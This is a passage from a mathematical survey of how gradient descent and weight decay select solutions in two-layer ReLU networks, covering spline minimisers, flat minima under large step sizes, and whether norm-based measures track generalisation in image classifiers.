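Since h is at most 1, the integral of |f″| is at least 2. It equals 2 only if all the curvature is at x = 1, where h reaches its maximum, and the broken line is the only such curve. For the squared integral, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives 4 ≤ ∫h² · ∫(f″)². The integral of h² is 2/3, so the integral of (f″)² is at least 6. It equals 6 only if f″ is proportional to h, which gives the natural cubic spline, with f″ = −3h.

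| Curve | ∫ \|f″\| | ∫ (f″)² |
|---|---|---|
| Broken line | 2 | infinite |
| Natural cubic spline | 3 | 6 |

The broken line's second score is infinite because of its corner. If we round the corner over a width of 0.1, the slope changes by about 2, so f″ is about −20 over that width and the integral of (f″)² is about 40. This integral doubles each time we halve the width, so it grows without limit as the rounded curve approaches the broken line.

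The squared integral also produces spectral bias. For a wave with amplitude A and frequency k, the average of (f″)² is A²k⁴/2, so the penalty grows as k⁴. This matches the k⁴ training time for networks that train only the output layer. Jin and Montúfar show that the network's function after t steps approximately minimises

sum of squared errors + (1/(ηt)) ∫ (f″)²/ζ dx

where f₀ = 0 and η is the step size multiplied by the width. For our three points, the minimiser is at first close to the flat line y = 1/3, the best straight fit. With ζ = 1, it has reached a share ηt/(ηt + 9) of its final bend after t steps, or half at ηt = 9.

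The variation norm also penalises fast waves, since the average of |f″| is proportional to Ak², but the penalty is the same for a sharp bend as for a gradual one that changes the slope by the same amount. A function with a few large kinks can therefore have a small variation norm and an infinite squared penalty.

Both descriptions extend to many inputs. Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, obtain the absolute version from the Radon transform, as in the bounded-variation description of Barron space. Jin and Montúfar obtain the squared version. If the initial input weights are uniform on the sphere and the biases are uniform over a wide enough range, their solution is a linear function plus a weighted sum of cubed distances to the training points. For our three points, it is

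f(x) = 3/2 − (|x|³ − 2|x − 1|³ + |x − 2|³)/4

which is the cubic spline again. Cubed distances treat all directions alike, so in many dimensions this solution has no means of singling out a hidden direction.

### Many solutions with the same norm

The squared penalty always has a single minimiser, but the absolute penalty may have infinitely many. Take the four points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0). If we join them with straight lines, the slopes are 1, 0 and −1, so the slope changes by 2 in total. We can also extend the two outer lines until they meet at (1.5, 1.5). The slope then changes from 1 to −1 at a single kink, which is again a total change of 2.

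Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, describes all the minimisers when the network also has a free linear term. At each interior data point, compare the slopes of the joining lines on either side. The data bend upwards there if the slope increases and downwards if it decreases. Between two neighbouring points:

- If the data bend in opposite directions at the two points, or don't bend at one of them, the solution is a straight line.
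- If the data bend in the same direction at both, the solution can be any piecewise linear curve that bends only in that direction and stays between the joining line and the extended neighbouring lines.
- Beyond the second and the second-to-last points, the solution continues along the outer joining lines.

The last rule determines the whole curve when there are only three points, but with our four points the height at x = 1.5 can be anything from 1 to 1.5.

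No minimiser is steeper than the steepest line joining neighbouring data points, which bounds its error when the data have no noise. If the target has slope at most L and the m examples are evenly spaced on the unit interval, every minimiser is within 2L/m of the target everywhere. Hanin notes that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

Trained networks do end up at different minimisers. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* shows networks of 20 and 100 units fitted to the same ten points with very weak weight decay. Both reached the smallest possible norm, 4.35, but computed different functions.

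If weight decay also applies to the biases, the penalty for a kink at x is √(1 + x²) times its change in slope. For the four points, the total penalty is then √2 + √5, or 3.65, for the two-kink solution and 2√3.25, or 3.61, for the one-kink solution, which is now the only minimiser. A small change in what the penalty covers can therefore affect which curve has the smallest norm.

### Noisy labels

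The choice between minimisers matters much more when labels contain noise. If the outer points move inwards, the data become (1 − δ, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2 + δ, 0). Joining the points still gives a height of 1 in the middle. The one-kink solution extends two lines of slope 1/δ and −1/δ, which meet at a height of 1 + 1/(2δ). For δ = 0.01, that height is 51, although no label exceeds 1, and both curves have a total change in slope of 200.

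Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, study the network that fits every noisy label exactly with the smallest norm, biases included, as the number of random examples grows. The inputs are uniform on an interval, and the label noise is independent. They compare this network with joining the points by straight lines, which leads to an error proportional to the noise level.

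The least-norm network's average absolute error settles at a constant multiple of the noise level, but its mean squared error tends to infinity. A rough calculation explains the difference. A spike of height H needs two unusually small gaps between inputs, one on each side. Each gap has a probability of order 1/H, so the spike has a probability of order 1/H². The mean of H^p is therefore finite for p below 2 and infinite for p = 2.

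If the inputs are evenly spaced, there are no small gaps, and even the squared error stays within a constant multiple of the noise level. Label noise alone therefore doesn't cause the failure. Joshi and colleagues add that if training balances the training error against the norm, instead of fitting every label, the learned function converges to the true one.

The norm does at least indicate a problem. With n evenly spaced points and noise of fixed size, the lines joining the points have slopes of order n, so the total change in slope is of order n². A generalisation bound of order norm/√n therefore grows with n. But the solution that joins the points and the one that extends the lines can have the same norm, so the norm doesn't show whether the error is moderate or enormous.

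### Training without a penalty

All these results describe minimisers of a norm, which gradient descent may not reach. In *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023) tested whether training reaches one in a case where the minimisers are known. They trained a network of 200 units to fit |x| at 15 evenly spaced points between 1 and 2 and at their mirror images between −2 and −1, which left a gap in the data from −1 to 1. The least-norm solutions are all the convex curves that follow |x| outside the gap, from |x| itself to max(|x|, 1), which is flat across the gap.

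Without weight decay, networks with small initial weights ended near |x|. Networks with initial weights ten times as large trained faster at first, but their curve in the gap was often not convex and so didn't have the smallest norm. Adding weight decay largely corrected this but made the fit slightly worse. The size of the initial weights and the strength of weight decay mattered far more than which of four training algorithms Park and colleagues used.

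They also trained networks of 12,000 units on a radial bump in up to 31 dimensions, with the value 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ball. Averaged over directions, the trained functions closely resembled a stretched version of the least-norm solution, even without weight decay. The sum of squared weights was about ten times as large with Adam as with the other algorithms. Much of that weight must have cancelled out, as in the path-norm example with two opposite units, so a large weight norm doesn't prove that the function is complicated.

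Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, prove that no norm can describe the selection exactly, even for a single unit max(0, w·x) trained from w = 0. Their example has three inputs and three data points:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

Every w = (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits these data for any γ > 0. The shortest has s = 0. But early in training the unit is active on the third input, and the gradient pushes s below zero. Once the unit becomes inactive on that input, s stops changing, near −0.04 for γ = 1 and near −0.21 for γ = 5.

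Suppose training always selected the solution that minimises some function R(w). The solutions reached for different γ would then all minimise R over the same line of candidates, so R would be equal at all of them. Vardi and Shamir rotate and rescale the example to show that R must be constant everywhere except at w = 0, so it can't explain which solution training selects.

The proof needs only a small departure from the smallest norm. For γ = 5, the selected vector is less than 0.1 percent longer than the shortest one. Vardi and Shamir also prove that, for a single unit trained from zero, the selected vector is never more than twice as long as the shortest solution. The distance from w to any exact solution w* starts at |w*| and never increases during training, so the final w has length at most 2|w*|.

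The paper reaches a similar negative conclusion for a hidden unit with a trainable output weight. The only bias that a function of the weights can express is that the input and output weights have equal size. This result relies on an assumption about the limit of very small initial weights, which the paper supports with simulations.

### Typical data in high dimension

The three-point example was designed to cause trouble, and random data might cause less. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses one or two ReLU units when the number of inputs d is at least of order n², which makes random input vectors nearly perpendicular to each other.

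A single unit with a positive output can fit only the positive labels, and its best output for negative labels is zero. The first gradient step pushes the weights away from the examples with negative labels. The unit soon becomes inactive on those examples, so later steps don't remove the component this push leaves in the weights. With one unit and only positive labels, gradient descent reaches the least-norm solution exactly. With two units of opposite sign, each fits the labels of its own sign and keeps a leftover component from the examples with the other sign.

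For inputs with variance 1 and labels of size about 1, the distance from the least-norm solution is of order √(n/d). Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close, which is true of the absolute distance when d is much larger than n. But the least-norm weights shrink at the same rate as d grows, so the relative difference stays bounded without vanishing. For example, with 100 examples, half of them with negative labels, and a million input dimensions, the distance is of order 0.007, and the least-norm weights have a length of about √(50/1,000,000), which is also 0.007.

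The theorem also assumes that the initial weights are small and make every unit active on every example. Otherwise, the single unit can start inactive on a positive example and stay inactive, and training then ends at a poor local minimum.

With exactly orthogonal inputs and many more units, training can select exactly the least-norm solution. Etienne Boursier and colleagues proved this in 2022 for gradient flow from vanishingly small weights, but the width needed is impractical. According to *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026), training on n examples typically misses this solution when the width is below about 2^n, which is about a billion units for 30 examples. The solution it reaches still has a norm within a constant factor of the smallest one, and that norm falls as the width grows.

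### Exact solutions for classification

For classification, the maximum-margin theorem describes more exactly which solution training selects, but only for infinitely wide networks. For finite networks, earlier theorems guarantee only that the rescaled weights under gradient flow approach a stationary point of the least-norm problem, which may not be a global minimum. At a stationary point, no small change in the weights reduces the norm to first order while keeping every margin at least 1.

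*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) finds all the global minima for data on a line with at least three label switches. A least-norm classifier equals 1 or −1 at the two points on either side of each switch. All its kinks lie in the stretches between switches and bend the curve back towards zero. There are generally infinitely many such classifiers when weight decay excludes the biases, but including them leaves only one, which has a single kink per stretch.

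Training on four points can miss the minimum-norm classifier. For example, suppose x = −2 and x = 1 have the label 1, and x = −1 and x = 2 have the label −1. The minimum-norm classifier has slopes −2, 1 and −2, so its norm is 3 + 3 = 6. With four units and free biases, there are also stationary points with norms of 7 and 11. If we add a linear term a₀x + b₀ with no penalty on its weights, every stationary point becomes a global minimum, and the minimum-norm classifier stays the same.

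In experiments with Adam and weak weight decay, networks with this linear term consistently came close to the global minimum. Without it, the best of 60 random starts usually reached the minimum, but the average stayed well above it.

Even very weak weight decay favours some least-norm classifiers over others. Drabik and colleagues prove that, with free biases, all the kinks in a stretch must lie between the same two neighbouring data points, because larger margins at every other point still lower the logistic loss. Most least-norm classifiers therefore can't be reached as the limit of penalised minimisers. They leave the corresponding unpenalised experiment to future work, since the direction of the weights can take extremely long to settle.

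## Noisy regression in high dimension: weight decay against large step sizes

When labels contain noise, a network that fits every example exactly also fits the noise. Weight decay discourages such a fit by penalising the path norm. A large step size can discourage it without a penalty, because gradient descent can't settle where the training loss curves too sharply. With a single input variable, a large step size prevents overfitting well over most of the data range. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) prove that this protection weakens rapidly as the number of input variables d grows.

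### Why large steps require a flat solution

Suppose the loss is ½λθ², where θ is a single weight and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so a step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, the same factor that multiplies each error pattern in kernel training. If λ is below 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, and θ approaches the minimum at zero. If λ is above 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. For η = 0.9, the limit on λ is about 2.2. With λ = 3, the factor is −1.7, and after ten steps θ is about 200 times as far from zero as it was at the start.

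With many weights, the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) measure the curvature in different directions, and near a minimum the same calculation applies to each direction separately. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the largest eigenvalue, known as the sharpness, is at most 2/η. In this literature, a "flat" or "stable" solution is one that meets this condition.

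Training often ends up close to the limit. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed in 2020 that sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, a regime they named the edge of stability. Training doesn't diverge at that point because the weights start to oscillate along the sharpest direction, which slowly pushes them towards lower sharpness, as Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues summarise in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026). According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), equations that treat the motion as a smooth average plus an oscillation closely match experiments.

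### From flatness to a weighted norm

The network f is a sum of units v·max(0, w·x − b) plus an output bias. The Hessian of half the mean squared error is the sum of two terms. One depends on the training errors and is small if the network fits well. The other is the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training inputs xᵢ, where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output at xᵢ with respect to all the weights.

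For each unit, let p be the share of examples on which it is active. Let s be the average distance of those examples beyond the unit's boundary, and x̄ their average input. A lower bound on the sharpness then takes three steps:

1. A mean of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean. The largest eigenvalue of the second part is therefore at least the squared length of the average ∇f(xᵢ).
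2. The output bias contributes 1 to this squared length. Each unit contributes p²s²|w|² through its output weight, and p²v²(1 + |x̄|²) through its input weights and bias.
3. Since a² + b² ≥ 2ab, a unit's two contributions add up to at least 2g|v||w|, where g = p² s √(1 + |x̄|²).

The third step uses the same inequality that turns weight decay into a path-norm penalty. After bounding the part of the Hessian that contains the training errors, Liang and colleagues conclude that every flat solution satisfies

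sum of g|v||w| ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)·E

where R bounds the length of the inputs and E is the root-mean-square training error. The left side is the path norm with each unit multiplied by its own g. The **weighted variation norm** extends this to infinitely wide networks. It ignores linear functions, and takes the smaller value of g from the two sides of each unit's boundary.

Weight decay penalizes a unit's weights equally however often the unit is active, whereas flatness hardly restricts a unit that is active on few examples. Because g contains p², a unit active on 1 percent of the examples counts 1/2,500 as much as one active on half of them, if |v||w|, s and x̄ are the same. The rarely active unit's weights can therefore be very large.

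### One input: the middle and the ends

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already analysed the case of one input. In the middle of the data, every kink has many examples on both sides, so g is bounded below and flatness limits the total change in slope, much as weight decay does. An exact fit to noisy labels at n evenly spaced points has a total change in slope of order n², so gradient descent can't settle on one unless the step size is at most of order 1/n², however many units the network has.

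For targets with a bounded total change in slope, flat solutions have a mean squared error of order n^(−4/5) in the interior, up to logarithmic factors. No method has a better exponent, and kernel methods have a worse one for the hardest of these targets. For uniformly distributed inputs, the interior can be the middle two thirds of the range.

The result assumes that the network fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does. This held in Qiao and colleagues' experiments over a wide range of step sizes, but they don't prove that gradient descent reaches such a solution. If the step size is too large, the limit on the change in slope excludes the true function.

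At the ends of the range, g falls to zero. When Liang and colleagues include the ends, their guarantee weakens to n^(−4/11), and they prove that no method can do better than n^(−1/2) for targets of bounded weighted norm. A rough calculation explains the n^(−1/2) limit. In a strip of width h at one end, g is at most of order h³, so a target can have about 1/h zigzags there, each with height about 1 and width about h², and still have a bounded weighted norm. With n = 1/h² examples, each zigzag contains only about one noisy example, which isn't enough to determine its shape, so the mean squared error stays at about h, or 1/√n.

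### Why high dimension leaves more room for rarely active units

Now let the inputs be uniform in the unit ball in d dimensions. A unit whose boundary lies a distance h inside the sphere is active only on a cap of height h. The cap contains a share of the data of order h^((d+1)/2), which makes g of order h^(d+2). For an output of 1 at the top of the cap, the unit needs |v||w| = 1/h, so it adds about h^(d+1) to the weighted norm. Ignoring constants, this contribution at h = 0.1 is 0.01 for d = 1, 10⁻⁶ for d = 5 and 10⁻²¹ for d = 20.

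The number of such caps also grows with the dimension d. An interval has only two ends, but the number of separate caps of height h that fit on a sphere is of order h^(−(d−1)/2). For h = 0.01, this is 10⁴ for d = 5 and 10¹⁹ for d = 20. The share of the data in the outermost tenth of the radius also grows, from 10 percent for d = 1 to 41 percent for d = 5 and 88 percent for d = 20.

Liang and colleagues build their hard targets for d above 1 from these caps:

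1. Cover much of the sphere with separate caps of height h. Put one unit on each, with an output of 1 or −1 at the top.
2. The weighted norm of the sum is at most of order h^((d+3)/2), while its ordinary path norm is of order h^(−(d+1)/2). For d = 5 and h = 0.01, these are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁶.
3. The caps together contain a share of the data of order h. Getting a fixed fraction of the signs wrong therefore causes a mean squared error of order h.
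4. If the noise variance is 1, learning the sign of a cap takes at least about one example inside it. With n of order h^(−(d+1)/2), many signs remain uncertain, and the error is of order h = n^(−2/(d+1)).

A strong weight-decay penalty would rule out these functions because of their enormous path norm. Flatness allows them.

### Rates and sample counts

The generalisation gap is the difference between training error and true error. For inputs distributed uniformly in the ball, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap of every flat solution is at most of order n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no estimate of the true error can be more accurate than order n^(−2/(d+1)) for all flat solutions at once. For low-norm solutions, they cite a gap of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension. The Rademacher bound given earlier shrinks faster, at order n^(−1/2), if the path norm stays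 fixed.

A second set of results concerns the mean squared distance from the true function. For flat solutions, the upper bound has the exponent (d+3)/(2d²+6d+3), and the lower bound has 2/(d+1), or 1/2 when d = 1. For networks trained with a path-norm penalty, the exponent is (d+3)/(2d+3), which never falls below 1/2. To reduce each bound tenfold, the number of examples must grow by the following factors:

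| Inputs d | Flat solutions, lower bound | Flat solutions, upper bound | Low-norm solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 560 | 18 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 42 |
| 20 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 74 |

If the constant in the lower bound and the noise variance were both 1, the first column would also be the number of examples needed for an error of 0.1, but the actual constants may depend on d. For five inputs, the two bounds for flat solutions are too far apart to show whether the number of examples needed is moderate or impractically large.

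The last column is also restricted to targets with bounded ordinary variation norm, while the other two cover the larger class of targets with bounded weighted norm. The lower bound on this larger class applies to every method, including weight decay. It therefore shows that flatness is a much weaker restriction than a small norm, but it does not show that gradient descent does badly on a simple target.

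The upper bound also needs an assumption, which Liang and colleagues call mild, that the network fits each example at least as closely as the true function does. This is stricter than the one-dimensional result's condition on the total training error, because it requires a nearly exact fit wherever the noise is close to zero.

### What gradient descent does on a simple target

To see which solutions training selects, Liang and colleagues used a linear target w·x with |w| = 1. The target's weighted norm is zero and its variation norm is small, so it is not difficult under either theory. They drew 512 inputs uniformly from the ten-dimensional unit ball, added noise of variance 1 to the labels, and trained networks of 2,048 units.

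| | Large steps | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Weight-decay strength | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared error against the noise-free target | 1.105 | 0.055 |
| Units | each active on at most about 10% of the examples, with large weights | all remain active, with small weights |

The sharpness of the first network oscillated around 2.2, as the theory predicts for η = 0.9. The errors in the table are for the training inputs, where an exact fit to the noisy labels would give an error of about 1. The first network had therefore fitted the noise almost completely. The target's mean square over the ball is 1/12, or 0.083, so a network that always outputs zero would have had about one thirteenth of the first network's error. The error with weight decay was only about a third lower than that of the zero network.

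Liang and colleagues call the pattern in the first network "neural shattering", because the units' boundaries cut the dataset into small pieces. Like the construction in the lower bound, this network has large weights on units that are rarely active.

The two runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so comparing them alone can't separate the two effects. Another experiment with five inputs varied only the step size, adjusting the number of passes to keep the product of the two constant. Larger steps left more units active on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the remaining active units grew. In another test with five inputs and less noise, large steps gave a higher error than small ones.

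Liang and colleagues also measured how the error falls as n grows from 32 to 512. With a step size of 0.2 and no weight decay, the exponent dropped to about 0.1 for five input dimensions, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many examples. With weight decay, the exponent stayed above 0.5. The upper bound for flat solutions gives 0.096 in five dimensions, but five sample sizes are too few to confirm such a close match.

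### Lines, spheres and images

A unit's ability to isolate examples depends on where the data lie. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) prove that for data on a union of m-dimensional balls inside a d-dimensional space, the generalisation gap of flat solutions is at most of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), although the constant may depend on d. On each ball, only the part of a unit's weight vector that lies along the ball affects where the unit is active, so extra dimensions don't provide new ways to isolate examples. In simulations with 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate whether the lines lay in 10 or 500 dimensions.

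A sphere is the opposite extreme, because a separate cap can isolate each data point. A network with at most n units can fit any n labels between −D and D exactly, with sharpness at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 512 examples and D = 1, that is 1.006, so even a step size of 1.9 doesn't rule out an exact fit to pure noise. If the units have no biases, all their boundaries pass through the centre and can't cut off small caps. For uniform data on the sphere, the gap is then at most roughly of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

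Training followed the same pattern. With 50 inputs and noise of variance 1, the error against the true function was 1.02 for data on a sphere and 0.07 for data on 20 lines. Most units in the network trained on the sphere were active on less than 10 percent of the examples, while many in the network trained on the lines were active on 10 to 40 percent.

Images seem closer to the favourable case. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 30,000 MNIST digits and on the same number of Gaussian inputs, labelling both with the same function plus noise. The network soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but on MNIST it did not do so for tens of thousands of steps. The rates for a uniform ball are therefore probably too pessimistic for images, at least for two-layer networks.

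Kwag and colleagues trained a deeper network, with two hidden layers, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and trucks. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they continued the run in two copies and halved the step size in one. With the larger step size, the network learned typical images more slowly but mislabelled and artificially distorted images faster. Most of the effect disappeared when they shifted each distorted image in a different random direction instead of a common one. In a smaller controlled test, they also found rarely active units with large weights.

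### Other measures of flatness, and another loss

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, prove that flat solutions generalise under certain conditions. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) and consider only networks that fit the training data exactly and whose trace is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. When the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a sum of a few ridge functions, these networks generalise if the label noise and the approximation error are low enough.

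This partly agrees with the case for weight decay. For ReLU units, Vardhan and colleagues show that the smallest trace reachable by rescaling a network's units is of order √d times its path norm, so the flattest networks in this sense also have low norm. Their theorem assumes that the noise vanishes as n grows, so it doesn't cover the simulation with noise of variance 1. A fixed step size also doesn't force the trace close to its minimum, since it limits only the largest eigenvalue.

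When the input coordinates are all −1 or 1, even a small trace may not ensure generalisation. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) compares two kinds of network that fit the parity x₁x₂ exactly on the training examples. One kind generalises, while the other memorises the examples and outputs zero on every other input. Both can have the same trace, but the generalising networks have smaller weights. The inputs are corners of a cube, so they lie on a sphere, where a unit can again isolate a single example. *Flatland* (2026) likewise reports that minimising the sharpness globally doesn't improve generalisation.

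The guarantees above for flat solutions all use the squared loss. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that flatness is an even weaker safeguard in classification, because the curvature of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as correct outputs grow. For n evenly spaced points on a line with any labels, they construct a network that outputs γ or −γ to match each label and has a sharpness of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For n = 100 and γ = 20, the sharpness is about 0.0004, apart from a constant, even if the labels are pure noise. Bounding the size of the weights restores a generalisation guarantee.

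## Trained image classifiers: whether weight norms track generalisation

For two-layer networks, a small enough norm guarantees that the error on new data stays close to the training error. Practical image classifiers have many layers, and nobody knows the norm of the function that assigns each photograph its correct label. But we can compute norms of the trained weights and test whether networks with smaller norms do better on new images.

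### Three measures on a tiny network

Write a deep ReLU network as f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₁x)), where each W is the weight matrix of one layer and σ(z) = max(0, z) acts on every unit. Three common measures are:

path norm = sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the absolute product of the weights along the path

spectral measure = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ / γ

distance from initialisation = √(|W₁ − W₁⁰|² + … + |W_L − W_L⁰|²)

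Here ‖W‖ is the matrix spectral norm, W⁰ is a layer's starting matrix, and |W|² is the sum of its squared entries. With several classes, the margin γ of an example is the output for the correct class minus the highest other output. Experiments usually use a low percentile of the margins over the training set, such as the tenth, so that a single example can't determine the result.

In 2017, Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved a generalisation bound that multiplies the spectral measure by a factor that grows with each layer's distance from a fixed reference matrix, such as its initial weights.

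Dividing by γ is necessary because a correct classifier's weights keep growing as long as training continues. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that a norm without this correction mostly indicates how far training ran.

For example, take f(x) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), whose sign gives the class. W₁ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and W₂ is (1, −1). Suppose every weight started at half its final value, and the training examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the margin is 1. Three changes to the weights leave every classification the same:

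| | Original weights | First layer × 10, second ÷ 10 | One unit: incoming × 10, outgoing ÷ 10 | Second layer × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm / margin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spectral measure | 1.41 | 1.41 | 10.05 | 1.41 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1 | 13.4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

The path norm divided by the margin is the only measure that stays the same in all four columns. It loses this advantage in most modern networks, because their normalisation layers bring each unit's inputs to a standard scale. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by 10 raises the path norm tenfold but doesn't change the function.

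### Bounds before and after training

Li, Ma and Wu (2020), in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms*, prove an a priori bound for the two-layer network that minimises the training error plus λ times a path norm. For ReLU units, noise-free labels and the smallest λ the theorem allows, half the mean squared error is at most

3‖f*‖²/(2m) + (4‖f*‖ + 2)λ, with λ = (8√(2 ln(2d + 2)) + 1)/√n

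plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. We can see how loose this is by inserting the dimensions of CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs and 50,000 training examples. Even for a target of norm 1 and a very wide network, the bound is about 0.95. Targets and outputs lie between 0 and 1 in this theorem, so half the squared error can never exceed 0.5. It takes about 180,000 examples to bring the bound below that trivial value.

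An a posteriori bound has the form

true error − training error ≤ constant × (norm of the trained weights)/√n

E and colleagues report that the norms of trained networks are so large that these bounds are almost always vacuous, meaning they exceed the largest possible error.

E and colleagues also object that such a bound is too easy to obtain. A strong enough norm always controls the gap between training and true error, because few functions are small in that norm. An extreme example is a norm that is infinite for everything except constant functions. A constant function has about the same error on training data and new data, but it can't classify images. The RKHS norm is a milder example, since it is infinite for a single ReLU unit.

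The gap must therefore be considered together with the approximation error. If a network fits all its training labels, its training error can't show that the norm is too strong for the target. Instead, the norm becomes very large, which makes the bound vacuous again.

### Comparisons from 2017 to 2023

The early evidence comes mostly from small networks and is now mainly of historical interest, although later work still uses many of the same tests.

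Neyshabur and colleagues trained VGG, an early deep convolutional network, on parts of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image.) The network reached zero training error in both cases. All four norm measures they tried, including path norms and a spectral measure, were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the number of examples. They also trained on 10,000 correctly labelled images together with a varying number of randomly labelled ones. More random labels produced higher test error and higher norms.

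The norms tracked generalisation less well when the width changed. On MNIST, the test error of two-layer networks kept falling as they grew wider, as in the 2014 experiment. The norm measures fell only up to 128 units, and beyond that the path norm increased. A version of the path norm that squares the weights did keep falling, but its bound also contains a factor for the width, which cancels the improvement.

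Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to nearly the same training loss, using every combination of three values for each of seven settings: width, depth, batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training). This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, and repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000.

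They compared over 40 measures with the generalisation gap by means of Kendall's rank correlation τ. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap. τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. They also calculated τ for groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings:

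| Measure | Overall τ | Pairs in the right order | Average τ, one setting changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 74% | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% | 0.311 |
| Size of all weights | 0.073 | 54% | 0.052 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | 37% | −0.341 |
| Spectral measure with distance factor | −0.537 | 23% | −0.434 |

The last column matters because depth alone explains much of the gap. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that captures depth perfectly and is otherwise random would have an overall τ of 0.362, almost the same as the path norm's, but an average of only 0.11 in the last column. The path norm therefore contains more information than depth, but not much more. Its average over the six settings other than depth is 0.21, which means it orders about 60 percent of pairs correctly.

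The spectral measure ranks most pairs of networks in the wrong order. In this study, deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps but larger spectral measures, giving a τ of −0.91 for changes in depth. More dropout also reduced the gap while increasing the spectral measure, the distance from initialisation and the overall size of the weights.

The best measure in the table is a form of sharpness. It measures how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10 percent. The limit that large step sizes place on curvature doesn't account for the size of the weights, so its failures on noisy data don't contradict this result. Neyshabur and colleagues had already argued that sharpness needs to be combined with a norm, because rescaling a network can change its sharpness arbitrarily. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain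 Generalization?* (2026) takes up this idea by combining measures of curvature with path, spectral, parameter and function norms.

Averaging a measure's performance over many kinds of change to the training can hide the kinds where it fails. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020 that a measure should work under every kind of change, so they judged the measures by their worst cases. They found that none was reliable under all changes.

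Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found in 2019 that several norm-based bounds grow with the number of training examples, while the test error falls. They also constructed a case in which no bound of the usual kind can work. Each input combines a clear signal with a lot of high-dimensional noise. A trained linear classifier uses the signal but also memorises the noise in its training examples. New noise is almost perpendicular to the memorised noise, so the classifier does well on new data. But if we reverse the noise in every training example, the classifier gets all of them wrong, although the reversed dataset was just as likely as the original. Any bound that holds for all likely datasets and all classifiers that training can produce, as Rademacher bounds do, must be at least as large as the gap between the classifier's error on the reversed dataset and its error on new data, which is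 close to 100 percent.

Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved further limits on tight bounds in 2023. Suppose a network can fit any labels, and two tasks agree on the training examples but differ elsewhere. The trained network and the training data are the same for both tasks, so a bound computed from them is also the same. The true errors can be very different, so the bound can't be close to both. A tight bound therefore needs assumptions about the task or the training algorithm.

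### ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST

The correlational studies compared networks whose generalisation differed. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, asked whether a measure stays the same when test error hardly changes. They call a measure fragile if small changes to training alter its value or trend without a corresponding change in error.

Their main example is the path norm of ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They use the version with squared weights, which takes a single pass through the network. One squares every weight, feeds in an input of all ones, adds up the outputs, divides by n and takes the square root. As the number of training examples rose from 100 to 50,000, the measure behaved as follows:

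| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path-norm measure |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1, with no steady trend |
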